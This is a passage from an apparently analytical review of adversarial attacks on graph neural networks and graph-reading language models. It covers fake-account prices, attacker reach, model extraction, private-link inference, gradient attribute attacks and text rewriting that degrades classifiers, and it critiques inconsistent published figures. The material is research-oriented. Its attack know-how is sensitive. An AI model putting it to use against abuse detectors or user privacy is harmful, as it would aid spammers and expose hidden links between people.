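Older results still have some value. Gosch and colleagues found that models rank in the same order under a strong attack whether or not one corrects for changes in the right answer, but under weak attacks the correction can change the ranking considerably. They also prove that for a node newly added to a fully labelled graph, the best possible classifier avoids both kinds of error, so robustness need not reduce accuracy. It is not yet known whether standard GNNs can come close to that classifier. Gosch and colleagues regard edge counts as only a starting point for a budget, and argue for limits based on what an attacker could realistically do.

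## Which parts of a platform can an attacker reach?

An attacker without access to a platform's internal systems can change only what an ordinary user can: text, links, reports and ratings. They can do this from as many accounts as they can register or buy. Many attack papers assume a more capable attacker. The table lists the places where an outsider can influence or observe a model.

| Surface | Who controls it | Social example | Learning example | Cost of a change | What the attacker must know |
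|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and profile fields | The account's owner | Biography, location tag | Forum post, stated level | Almost nothing | Which wording or values move the prediction |
| Links | The account at one end, or both for friendships | Follows, shares | Answers, enrolments | One action, plus consent where the platform requires it | Which links the model counts, and which nodes are unlike the target |
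| New accounts | Whoever registers, unless the platform refuses | Fake followers | Invented learners | Cents on large social platforms, more where a school issues the accounts | How to pass registration and avoid removal |
| Labels | Users supply reports and ratings; the platform decides how to use them | Abuse reports | Course ratings | One action per account | Whether reports count, and how much |
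| Data kept for retraining | The platform | Last month's likes | Stored answers | Keeping false data in place until the next training run | When the model retrains, and on what |
| Visible outputs | The platform | Recommendations, removals | Mastery estimates, next exercise | One query, or a long wait | Which part of the system produced the output |

### Text and profile fields

An account's owner can rewrite its text without anyone else's consent. Alsmadi and colleagues sort the published attacks on social-media text by the size of the change: single characters, single words (often replaced by synonyms) or whole sentences. Some of these attacks, such as DeepWordBug, treat the classifier as a black box. DeepWordBug alters words one at a time, ranks them by how much each change shifts the classifier's output, and then misspells the most important ones. It needs a score for every attempt, but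 abuse filters on social platforms rarely show users their scores.

Account owners do not control every attribute. They cannot backdate an account, and Facebook's DEC deliberately relies on features that depend on other people's behaviour. On a learning platform, learners cannot reword an exercise to confuse the model, because only its author controls the text.

### Whose links can an attacker change?

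Xu, Lanier and colleagues argue in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) that attackers should concentrate on attributes. They reason that users largely or fully control their own attributes, whereas changing which nodes and links exist is hard or impossible without access to the model builder's data. Their example is a user in St Petersburg, Russia, who wants a model to identify a comment as coming from St. Louis. The user can change the comment's language, time and location tag without changing the graph. They add that models are robust to attacks on the graph because training graphs often have nodes or links missing at random.

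An outside attacker can follow an account or share a post as easily as they can edit their own biography. They can also request a friendship, but the other person has to accept. They cannot make two other users follow each other or end a friendship between them.

The point about missing data is even weaker. Random gaps in the data may prepare a model for lost links, but Chen and colleagues found that adding links is usually more dangerous than removing them.

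Attributes and links are also harder to separate than the argument implies. Xu and colleagues built the graph for one of their datasets by linking passages of text with similar embeddings. They kept those links fixed during the attack, but if a platform rebuilt such a graph after a user rewrote a passage, that passage would have different neighbours. LinkedIn adds artificial edges between members with similar profiles, so an attacker there could also change their links by editing their profile.

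A realistic limit on an attacker's links is therefore narrower than "any edge" and wider than "none". If $C$ is the set of accounts the attacker controls, then

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} \quad \text{unless } i \in C \text{ or } j \in C.$$

Cora has 2,708 nodes, so an attacker who can change any edge can choose from about 3.7 million pairs of nodes. An attacker who controls only ten nodes can choose from about 27,000, less than 1% of the total.

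How much an attacker is limited by being unable to delete other people's links depends on whose classification they want to change. It matters little to a spammer who wants their own account to look genuine, because the spammer controls one end of every link the attack needs to change. Chen and colleagues changed only the target's own links, so their result is relevant to this spammer on a network where anyone can follow anyone, although the spammer would still have to find the right account to follow without seeing the model.

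If the target is somebody else's account, the attacker can link only accounts they own to it, and those accounts need attributes that shift the prediction as the attacker intends. A standard GCN treats an unwanted follower as a neighbour, whereas a model that aggregated only from the accounts a user had chosen to follow would ignore that follower.

On a learning platform, learners submit answers, while experts usually decide which concepts to link to each exercise. A learner therefore cannot change those links, but false answers from several accounts can shift an exercise's estimated difficulty, which affects everyone who attempts it.

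Studies often motivate an attack with one level of access and then test another. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) studied language models that take graph data as part of their input. They note that attackers on social networks often control only a few bot accounts. Their simulated attacker does not know the model, a setting they call black-box, but has complete access to its training or inference data and changes 10% of the edges. In Cora, a citation network, that is about 540 links, which the attack may place between any two papers. An attacker who can change any edge can do at least as much damage as one who makes the same number of changes from their own accounts, so such experiments are more useful as a warning about the worst case than as an estimate of what a few bots could do.

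### What new accounts cost

Researchers usually express an attack budget as a number of edges or nodes, but a manipulator spends money and time, and the prices are low. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes an experiment in which NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought fake engagement for 126 of its own posts on seven platforms in autumn 2025. The sellers delivered it from 30,011 accounts. Fake accounts cost about one euro cent each on Instagram and X, 9 cents on Facebook and 72 cents on the Russian network VKontakte. The 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views reportedly cost €252 in total. The publication gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so that figure may be a mistake.

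An attacker also needs the accounts to stay active. Platforms had removed 50.4% of the identified accounts after five weeks, compared with 13% in the 2024 round. Removal rates varied widely by platform: VKontakte removed 96%, X 82%, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. Facebook and Bluesky suspended automatically created accounts immediately, while TikTok and YouTube let scripts register without a CAPTCHA.

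At 1.3 cents per account, the price on X, the attacker in the averaging example would pay roughly 7 cents for five ordinary accounts or €1.33 for 102, depending on the target's degree. If 82% of the accounts disappear within five weeks, the attacker must buy about 570 to have 102 left. That costs a little over €7, which is more than five times as much but still cheap. This estimate ignores the work of making the accounts look suitable, and no platform classifies accounts with a plain average. The estimate may also overstate the losses, because the accounts in the experiment had drawn attention by selling engagement in bulk.

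Most platforms try to limit registration by sending a code to a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) indexes what vendors charge to get past this check. Over a year, the global average price was $0.08 to $0.12 on Meta, X, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and Amazon, but $1.02 on WhatsApp. Prices also vary with the phone number's country, from $0.10 in the United Kingdom to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. A cheap verification may not work. The researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another.

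Neither source gives prices for accounts on learning platforms. An open course site that requires only an email address is probably at least as easy to join as a social network. If a school creates accounts from its class lists, an outsider would have to take over an existing account or persuade a real learner to cooperate.

### Labels and stored data

A false label misleads training directly, because training treats it as the right answer. How easily users can supply one depends on the task. In abuse detection, a malicious report affects the training of a system like DEC only if it triggers an automatic rule or convinces a reviewer. In a 2019 experiment, NATO StratCom COE reported a sample of fake accounts and found more than 95% of them still active three weeks later. A platform that pays little attention to reports protects users poorly, but it is also hard to manipulate with false ones.

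Recommenders and models of learners have less of a barrier between an attacker and the training labels. A recommender learns to predict course ratings or enrolments, so an attacker can create labels by rating courses or enrolling in them. In knowledge tracing, each answer is the label for the prediction just before it and an input to every later prediction, so a learner who answers falsely corrupts both the label and the input.

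False data can influence a future version of a model only if it is still there when the platform retrains. Outsiders seldom know when that happens, but the removal rates give some idea of how likely the data is to last that long. On TikTok, 96% of the accounts in the 2025 experiment would still have existed if the platform had retrained five weeks later. Removing an account does not always remove its effects, since likes and comments from deleted bots stayed visible on VKontakte. Whether those likes and comments also stayed in any training data is unknown.

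Attackers can influence which data some systems select for retraining. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends pages it cannot classify confidently to human analysts and learns from their decisions. An attacker can get a page into this process by making it ambiguous, but an analyst then chooses its label.

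### Copying a model through its outputs

An attacker can learn from a model's outputs without changing anything. In *model extraction*, the attacker submits queries, records the outputs and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. The surrogate may be valuable in itself and useful for planning an evasion attack.

In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve extraction attacks on ten public graphs, including citation networks and graphs of products bought together. They measured *fidelity*, the share of test nodes for which the copied model and the original give the same answer. At medium query budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the graphs, and most attacks took minutes to run. Fidelity was lower on some graphs, such as one of 169,343 scientific papers in 40 classes, where the best attacks reached about 75% to 82% with a quarter of the full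 query budget.

Most of the defences tested did not prevent copying. Several were watermarks, which are secret patterns of responses that let an owner recognise a stolen model. On a graph of computer products, four watermarks were fully detectable in the original model, but detection fell to between 0% and 59% in the copies.

Attackers can still extract a model under tighter query limits. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) build the main part of the copy without querying the original, then use a small, fixed number of queries on the most informative data. They report success on eight datasets. *Dagger* (2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the predicted class, without probabilities, and can query at most 5% of the training graph. The queries are about real nodes in that graph, so they look like ordinary use. A model's explanations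 of its predictions reveal more about it, and *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) uses both the explanations and the predictions to train the copy.

All of these attacks need an interface that returns predictions for nodes the attacker chooses. Cloud services that sell predictions offer one, but a social platform's abuse detector does not, and users of LinkedIn and Snap never see the GNN's output directly. A tutoring program that updates a learner's mastery estimate after every answer is closer to the experimental setting, because the learner can try different answers and see how the estimate changes.

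A faithful copy of a model is also not necessarily useful for evasion. Fidelity measures agreement on ordinary nodes, whereas an attacker attempting evasion looks for unusual ones, and most of the attacks Wu and colleagues tested transferred poorly between models.

### Inferring private links

A model's outputs can also reveal the data it uses. In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. In *link inference*, the attacker tries to find out whether two nodes are linked. The link might be a hidden friendship or a learner's enrolment in a course.

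The simplest method uses the fact that aggregation makes neighbours alike. If $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the class probabilities that a model gives for two nodes, the attacker computes their cosine distance,

$$s(u,v) = 1 - \frac{p_u \cdot p_v}{\lVert p_u \rVert \, \lVert p_v \rVert},$$

and guesses that pairs with a small distance are linked. *Lethe* (2026) uses this test to check whether a model still reveals links that its owner has tried to make it forget. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair looks more linked than a randomly chosen unlinked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Homophily causes false alarms, because two strangers with the same interests may also have similar outputs.

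An attacker with more information can train a classifier to infer whether two nodes are linked. In *Adversarial Signed Graph Learning with Differential Privacy* (2025), the simulated attacker sees the embedding of every node and has a separate set of node pairs known to be linked or unlinked, some of them from the graph under attack. A signed graph has positive and negative edges, which can represent trust and distrust, or right and wrong answers on a learning platform.

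*Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (2025) describes LinkTeller, an attack that changes one node's attributes and checks whether another node's output changes. The four accounts from the first section show why this can work. Suppose Cem's share of advertisements drops from 0.9 to 0 in a two-layer GCN with all weights set to 1. Dia and Ana are both linked to Cem, and their values fall by 0.31 and 0.20. Ben has no direct link to Cem but is connected to him through Ana, so his value falls by 0.12. A threshold between 0.12 and 0.20 therefore separates the accounts linked to Cem from the one that isn't.

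A platform user can change only their own attributes, and Cem already knows who his contacts are. But if he changed his attributes and could see Ben's output change in response, he would learn that Ben is linked to one of those contacts, which Ben may have chosen to hide. This is hard to do on most social platforms because users cannot see the model's outputs for other people.

### How real manipulators behave

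There is little evidence that real manipulators use a model to calculate their changes. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom is a Meta employee, explain why this would be difficult on Facebook. The company's defence against spam has four layers, which look for automated actions, illegitimate access (such as fake accounts), suspicious activity and, last, forbidden content. A blocked attacker usually cannot tell which layer blocked them. The platform may ban the account, remove the post, ask the user to prove they are human or wait, and the same input can produce different responses at different times. The first layer is meant to stop the rapid repeated queries on which many black-box attacks rely.

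The best direct evidence concerns phishing pages. In July 2022, a commercial phishing detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages imitating frequently targeted sites. Apruzzese and colleagues checked about half of them, stopping when they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. These pages had blurred or cropped logos, or company names that were restyled or missing. Such changes don't require calculating a gradient, which shows what small change to an input would do the most damage. However, only the attackers could confirm how they made the pages.

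The sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would exclude a perfectly optimised page that the detector accepted with high confidence. The pages were also inputs to image classifiers, and there is less comparable evidence about attacks on graphs.

More recent work repeats the conclusion without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns the detection of intruders in computer networks, relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues when it states that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. The market for fake engagement also supports the conclusion. The commercial bots in the 2025 experiment mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams, advertising and other non-political material. The more sophisticated accounts used AI-generated text and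 images to blend into conversations, which makes them more convincing to people and doesn't require calculating an attack against a particular model.

One plausible reason attackers choose simple tricks is that more sophisticated attacks take more skilled work. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. The winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but spent far more human time than the contestant in third place. Its two members submitted their last entry on day 42, while the third-place contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The winners had considered copying the detectors first but decided against it because it would have taken too many queries, which counted against them in the ranking. Skilled work like this is becoming cheaper as AI systems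 take over more programming, so simple tricks may not remain the better choice they were in 2022.

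## What happens when an attacker changes only the node attributes?

When an attacker rewrites a profile or a post, the model still aggregates over the same neighbours, but some of the numbers it adds up are now false. An attacker who knows the model can calculate which attributes to change more easily than which links to change. A link is either present or absent, but attributes computed from text can often change by any small amount, so the attacker can use calculus to find the most damaging change.

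### Following the gradient

Training works out how a model's error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can run the same calculation on the input and move it the other way. Let $x$ be a node's attributes, $y$ its correct class and $J(\theta, x, y)$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss rises as each attribute rises. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step:

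$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every attribute moves by $\epsilon$, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards if it lowers it. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

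The projection $\Pi$ brings $x$ back to the nearest allowed point if a step exceeds the budget. Recalculating the gradient helps because ReLUs switch on and off as the attributes change, so the gradient at the starting point soon goes out of date.

In a GNN, the gradient also passes along links. The model's prediction for Ana depends on Cem's attributes, so an attacker who controls Cem's account can use Ana's loss in these formulas to work out how to change Cem's attributes.

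The budget $\epsilon$ is a distance, which researchers measure in three ways. $L_\infty$ limits the largest change to any one attribute, $L_2$ limits the straight-line distance, and $L_1$ limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The same $\epsilon$ allows very different attacks under each. Suppose a text is represented by 768 numbers, and the model's score is a weighted sum of them in which every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can move the score by up to 0.768 under $L_\infty$, 0.028 under $L_2$ and 0.001 under $L_1$.

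### An experiment with passages as nodes

Xu and colleagues argue that attackers should concentrate on attributes. They tested this on the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer and on HellaSwag, a collection of short passages for testing whether a language model can pick a sensible ending. To turn HellaSwag into a graph, they used BERT, an older language model, to convert the start of each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, then linked any two passages whose vectors had a cosine similarity above a threshold. They trained a GCN and a GAT on this graph to predict each passage's category. Although the paper mentions "literacy applications", HellaSwag contains no data about learners.

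Their PGD attack changes only the $K$ nodes with the most links, which they hypothesize influence the model most. They do not give a value for $K$ or compare these nodes with others, so the hypothesis remains untested. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, after an attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Measure of distance | HellaSwag | Cora |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 95.5 | 77.3 |
| $L_2$ | 83.3 | 1.0 |
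| $L_\infty$ | 30.3 | 0.9 |

The order matches the arithmetic above. In a second experiment, they used only $L_2$ and raised the budget $\epsilon$. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 98.5% with no attack to 62.1% at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 30.3% at 0.6 and above. On Cora it fell from 92.0% to 76.1% at 0.1 and 31.9% at 0.2 and above.

Some of these numbers cannot be right, and others are less precise than they look. Accuracy on Cora under $L_2$ at 0.1 is 1.0% in the first experiment and 76.1% in the second. The clean result for the GCN on Cora, 93.94%, is also doubtful. Both it and the validation accuracy beside it are identical to those for the GAT on HellaSwag. Most of the other Cora scores fit a test set of 1,000 papers, on which 93.94% is impossible, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.

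Nearly all the HellaSwag accuracies are multiples of 1/66, which suggests a test set of only 66 passages. Each passage is then worth 1.5 percentage points. Without an attack, the GCN classified 61 passages correctly in one table and 65 in another. Under the $L_1$ attack, it classified 63 correctly.

Accuracy may level off because the model has started giving every node the same answer, which is more likely than the inherent robustness that Xu and colleagues suggest. On Cora, both the accuracy (31.9%) and the loss (1.86) are identical for every budget from 0.2 to 1.0. A model that considered all seven subjects equally likely would have a loss of $\ln 7$, or 1.95, so this one has almost stopped distinguishing between papers. It would score 31.9% by assigning every paper the most common subject if that subject accounted for 319 of the 1,000 test papers. Xu and colleagues do not report the class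 sizes, but the same 31.9% appears under a different attack. On HellaSwag, accuracy levels off in the same way at 20 passages out of 66.

The experiment therefore shows that free movement of the vectors can ruin an undefended GCN, but not how large a budget this takes.

### Moving every vector towards the mean

Xu and colleagues also tested two attacks that they classify as poisoning. One moves each node's vector $e_i$ towards the average of all the vectors, $\bar e$:

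$$\tilde e_i = (1-\lambda)\,e_i + \lambda\,\bar e$$

The idea is to make the nodes harder to tell apart. But for any two nodes,

$$\tilde e_i - \tilde e_j = (1-\lambda)(e_i - e_j),$$

so the shift multiplies every difference by the same number. The effect is like lowering the contrast of a photograph. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, all the information is still there, and a model trained on the shifted vectors could recover it by using larger weights.

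The results on Cora agree with this for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9, where accuracy stayed between 88% and 92% and was slightly higher at 0.9 than at 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.92$, accuracy dropped from 91.5% to 31.3%. The formula does not explain this drop, because the differences between vectors only shrink from 10% of their original size to 8%. In a GCN, the constant part $\lambda \bar e$ also adds a term that varies slightly with a node's degree, since the aggregation weights do not add up to exactly 1, but this term changes smoothly too. Training probably failed, for example because the learning rate or number of steps no longer suited such small differences. The attack removes the information only at $\lambda = 1$, where all the vectors are identical. Accuracy there was 30.9%, about the same as at 0.92.

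The other attack borrows from *contrastive learning*, which trains a model by pulling some representations together and pushing others apart. It searches for new vectors that are similar to one another and unlike the originals. With $e$ for the original vectors, $e^*$ for the new ones and $\mathrm{sim}$ for similarity, it minimises

$$-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{sim}(e^*_i, e^*_j) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_i \log\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(e_i, e^*_j)\big).$$

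Here $\lambda$ balances the two aims. The formula includes neither the model nor a limit on how far a vector may move. The table gives the accuracies (%) that Xu and colleagues report for both attacks.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | Mean shift | Contrastive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | GCN | 92.4 | 28.2 | 56.1 |
| HellaSwag | GAT | 93.9 | 14.5 | 54.5 |
| Cora | GCN | 93.9 (doubtful) | 31.3 | 31.9 |
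| Cora | GAT | 80.1 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 65.3 | 22.3 | 30.8 |
| CiteSeer | GAT | 65.8 | 17.8 | 19.6 |

The mean-shift result for the GCN on Cora matches the result for $\lambda = 0.92$. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the table would have shown 91.5% and the attack would have looked harmless. The two HellaSwag results for the mean shift fit a test set of 131 passages, not 66, so the accuracies before and after the attack probably come from different passages.

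It is also doubtful that the contrastive attack is a poisoning attack. Xu and colleagues define poisoning as an attack that makes the trained model do worse on untouched test data. They report that accuracy settled at around 90% on clean data and fell to 33% on the altered data. By their definition, the attack mostly failed as poisoning, and the damage came from changing the model's input at prediction time, as in an evasion attack.

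They conclude that evasion attacks do more damage than poisoning. On Cora, this depends on which PGD result is correct, because 1.0% is far below the poisoning results but 31.9% is about the same.

They also tried attacks designed to change links as well as attributes. One was Nettack, which *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced in the first study of attacks on graphs with attributes. Nettack had only a modest effect when it was restricted to attributes, and it did more damage when it could also change links. Metattack left accuracy on HellaSwag almost unchanged.

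Xu and colleagues motivate their work with a user who edits their own comment, but they did not test that case. The mean shift and the contrastive attack change every node in the graph, which no ordinary user could do. All the attacks on HellaSwag change the vectors rather than the passages, and there may be no text that BERT would turn into the altered vector. The links also stayed fixed. Xu and colleagues tested no defences, and they leave both defences and turning vectors back into text to future work.

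### How to spread a budget over the graph

Xu and colleagues assumed that well-connected nodes are the best ones to change. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive how much to change each node. They start by removing the ReLUs from a GCN with $L$ layers, which makes it linear. If $\Delta X$ is the table of changes to the attributes, the model's output then changes by

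$$R = \hat A^L \,\Delta X\, W, \qquad W = W_0 W_1 \cdots W_{L-1}.$$

The attacker wants to make $R$ as large as possible. Mafi and colleagues measure its size by the spectral norm, $\|R\|_2$, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. The budget $\gamma$ limits the sum of the squares of all the changes. Mafi and colleagues assume that the graph is connected and undirected, and that the attacker knows the weights, can change every node's attributes and can make fractional changes.

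Their proof expands $\Delta X$ in the eigenvectors of $\hat A$, but there is a shorter route to the same answer. The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, so

$$\|\hat A^L \,\Delta X\, W\|_2 \;\le\; \|\hat A^L\|_2 \,\|\Delta X\|_2 \,\|W\|_2 \;\le\; 1 \cdot \sqrt{\gamma} \cdot s_1,$$

where $s_1$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector. The 1 is there because $\hat A$ never lengthens a vector. There is one vector whose length it preserves, the vector $v$ with entries $\sqrt{d_i}$, where $d_i$ is again the degree plus one. For each node $i$, the sum runs over its neighbours and itself, which makes $d_i$ terms:

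$$(\hat A v)_i = \sum_j \frac{\sqrt{d_j}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}} = \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} = \sqrt{d_i}$$

The attacker therefore reaches the maximum by moving every node's attributes in the direction $w_1$ that $W$ stretches most, by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$:

$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\; \frac{v}{\|v\|_2}\; w_1^\top$$

Mafi and colleagues call this the *separation principle*, because the graph alone determines how much each node changes and the weights alone determine the direction. In the four-account example, Ana and Cem ($d = 3$) each receive 30% of the budget, and Ben and Dia ($d = 2$) each receive 20%. The budget counts squared changes, so the changes grow more slowly than degree. An account with 99 links receives 25 times the budget of one with three links but moves only five times as far.

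The result is exact for the linear model. It does not always give an upper limit for the real network, although Mafi and colleagues claim that it does because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. Take a single node with one attribute $x$, two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and an output that adds the two units. Without ReLUs, the output is always $x - x = 0$, but with ReLUs it is $|x|$, which an attacker can change by changing $x$.

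### What the closed-form attack achieves

The resulting attack, SepAttack, needs no gradients, but it does need the model's weights. Mafi and colleagues adapted it to attack one chosen node by flipping a few of its 0/1 attributes, which record whether a paper contains certain words. They attacked 40 papers in each of two citation graphs, Cora and CiteSeer, with five repetitions. With five flips in the target paper itself, SepAttack succeeded in 23.0% of attacks on Cora, compared with 19.5% for Nettack restricted to attributes, a difference of seven attacks out of 200. On CiteSeer the figures were 19.5% and 10.5%. SepAttack has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora compared with roughly 350 for Nettack.

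Both success rates are low compared with the effect of changing links. On Cora, five well-chosen words change fewer than one in four predictions. Chen and colleagues could change about four in five with a single edge, although they searched exhaustively and trained their models differently.

When the attack covers the whole graph, PGD does more damage than the one-step method, which is the $L_2$ version of FGSM. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a GCN lost to each attack with $\gamma = 100$.

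| Dataset | Attributes | SepAttack | One gradient step | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0 or 1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| CiteSeer | 0 or 1 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | Continuous | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | Continuous | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

One likely reason is that SepAttack maximises how far the outputs move, not how many predictions become wrong. It may use part of its budget to move outputs that were already wrong, or to move others in a direction that does not change the prediction.

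Degree also matters less than the theorem might suggest. When Mafi and colleagues replaced the $\sqrt{d_i}$ allocation with equal changes to every node, the attack weakened by only 3 to 10 points. Random amounts weakened it much more. On Cora-ML, they reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 74.3%, while the full attack reduced it to 28.1%. Some random amounts are negative, so neighbours' changes partly cancel when the GCN adds them up. Most of the attack's strength therefore seems to come from moving all the nodes the same way.

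Mafi and colleagues expected SepAttack to work on other architectures because half of its formula depends only on the graph. On Cora-ML and PubMed, SepAttack, PGD and the one-step method, each computed for a GCN, did almost exactly as much damage to the GAT, GraphSAGE and two other models as to the GCN. On Cora and CiteSeer, SepAttack kept only 20% to 73% of its effect, while PGD kept 64% to 92%. Mafi and colleagues suggest that different architectures learn a similar $w_1$ from continuous attributes but not from 0/1 ones. They could test this by comparing the $w_1$ directions that the architectures learn.

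On three small graphs of university web pages with little homophily, SepAttack beat PGD by 6.5 to 11.9 points on average. However, Mafi and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue of $\hat A$ for these graphs is about 2.2 to 2.3, while their proof shows that it must be 1 for any undirected graph. The theorem requires a symmetric adjacency matrix, so the one used here cannot have met that requirement, perhaps because hyperlinks have a direction.

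The main results are also inconsistent. With the same budget, SepAttack reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 65.4% in one experiment and to 16.0% in another, which tested training against the attack. The experiments split the papers into training and test sets differently, but accuracy before the attack was almost the same (82.6% and 82.7%). If they also scaled the attributes differently, that could explain the gap, because the same budget would allow a much larger relative change in the second experiment.

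### Popular accounts as sources and as targets

Well-connected accounts are good places to change attributes, but they are hard to attack by adding links. Both effects follow from how a GCN weights links. Suppose a single layer has no trained weights, one account has 99 links, another has three, and all their neighbours have three. Raising the popular account's attribute by 1 changes the output for each of its 99 neighbours by $1/\sqrt{100 \times 4}$, or 0.05. The same change to the small account's attribute changes the output for each of its three neighbours by 0.25. Including the change in each account's own output, the total is about 5 for the popular account and 1 for the small one.

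Changing the popular account affects more predictions, but an attacker who wants to flip the prediction for one particular neighbour would do better with the small account. The targeted version of SepAttack therefore weights each node by its influence on the target instead of by $\sqrt{d_i}$.

The links that spread the popular account's influence also make it the harder of the two to flip by adding links, because new neighbours have to outweigh the 99 it already has.

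On a social platform, the accounts with the most links usually belong to celebrities and companies. An attacker could take over one of these, but could not realistically adjust every account at once, as the theorem assumes. Mafi and colleagues also tested an attacker limited to about 100 randomly chosen nodes. Changing their attributes in proportion to $\sqrt{d_i}$ worked better than changing them equally, although there is no proof that this is the best choice.

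### From vectors to readable text

A user can change only the text, which the platform turns into numbers. *Intruding with Words* (2024) attempted an attack, called WTGIA, under this restriction. According to Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, WTGIA adds new nodes to the graph and uses gradient steps to choose the words that their texts should contain. A language model then writes the texts with a restricted vocabulary.

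Lei and colleagues repeated this attack and compared it with TextFooler, which replaces single words in existing texts with words of similar meaning. Each attack assumes a particular *encoder*, the method that turns text into numbers. WTGIA assumes a bag of words, which records only which words a text contains, and TextFooler assumes MiniLM, a small language model. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora, in per cent, with each of three encoders.

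| Encoder used by the GCN | No attack | WTGIA | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 86.0 | 59.3 | 85.3 |
| MiniLM | 86.4 | 83.5 | 57.3 |
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 85.4 | 87.4 |

Each attack does serious damage only when the attacker has guessed the encoder correctly. Doubling WTGIA's budget lowered accuracy to 47.9% with a bag of words but only to 85.0% with RoBERTa, another language model. The pattern also holds on a graph of Reddit users, whom the model classifies by how active they are. TextFooler reduced accuracy there from 67.0% to 53.8% with MiniLM, but a GCN with RoBERTa still scored 66.4% under attack.

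Xu and colleagues avoided this obstacle by changing vectors directly, so their results are better read as an upper limit on what a text attack might achieve than as a forecast. A platform that keeps its encoder secret is partly protected, at least against attacks that carefully adjust individual words.

Lei and colleagues found that a cruder method works regardless of the encoder. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, to rewrite a node's text at about the same length so that it no longer fitted the node's class or, where possible, its neighbours' classes. The attacker needs to know the classes of the node and its neighbours, but does not need gradients or access to the model under attack.

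The rewritten texts are fluent, but their meaning has changed, and the scoring still counts the original class as correct. If someone replaces an abstract about neural networks with one about genetic algorithms, a classifier that changes its answer is arguably right. Gosch and colleagues raise the same objection to large changes to a node's links. The attack makes most sense where the true class does not depend on the text, as with a fake account that copies a gardener's biography. It is less useful to a spammer whose advertisement has to remain in the post.

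### When a language model reads the graph

Some newer systems replace the GNN with a language model that reads the nodes' texts. Lei and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, to answer with a node's class. In the version they call SFT-neighbor, the prompt contains the node's text and the texts of up to six neighbours, starting with those that have the most links. The table shows this version's accuracy, in per cent, before an attack, after an attack that changed a fifth of the links, and after GPT-4o-mini rewrote 40% of the test nodes' texts.

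| Dataset | Nodes | No attack | Links changed | Texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Papers | 88.3 | 82.4 | 75.7 |
| CiteSeer | Papers | 76.2 | 71.5 | 43.8 |
| PubMed | Papers | 95.1 | 94.7 | 72.3 |
| WikiCS | Wikipedia articles | 87.8 | 86.0 | 51.5 |
| History | Books | 86.8 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Instagram | Users | 69.2 | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| Reddit | Users | 66.7 | 62.3 | 65.5 |

The model resists changed links well but depends heavily on the text. If it misclassified every rewritten node and did as well as before on the other 60%, its accuracy would be about 46% on CiteSeer and 53% on WikiCS. Measured accuracy was slightly lower, so the attack succeeded almost every time on these two graphs.

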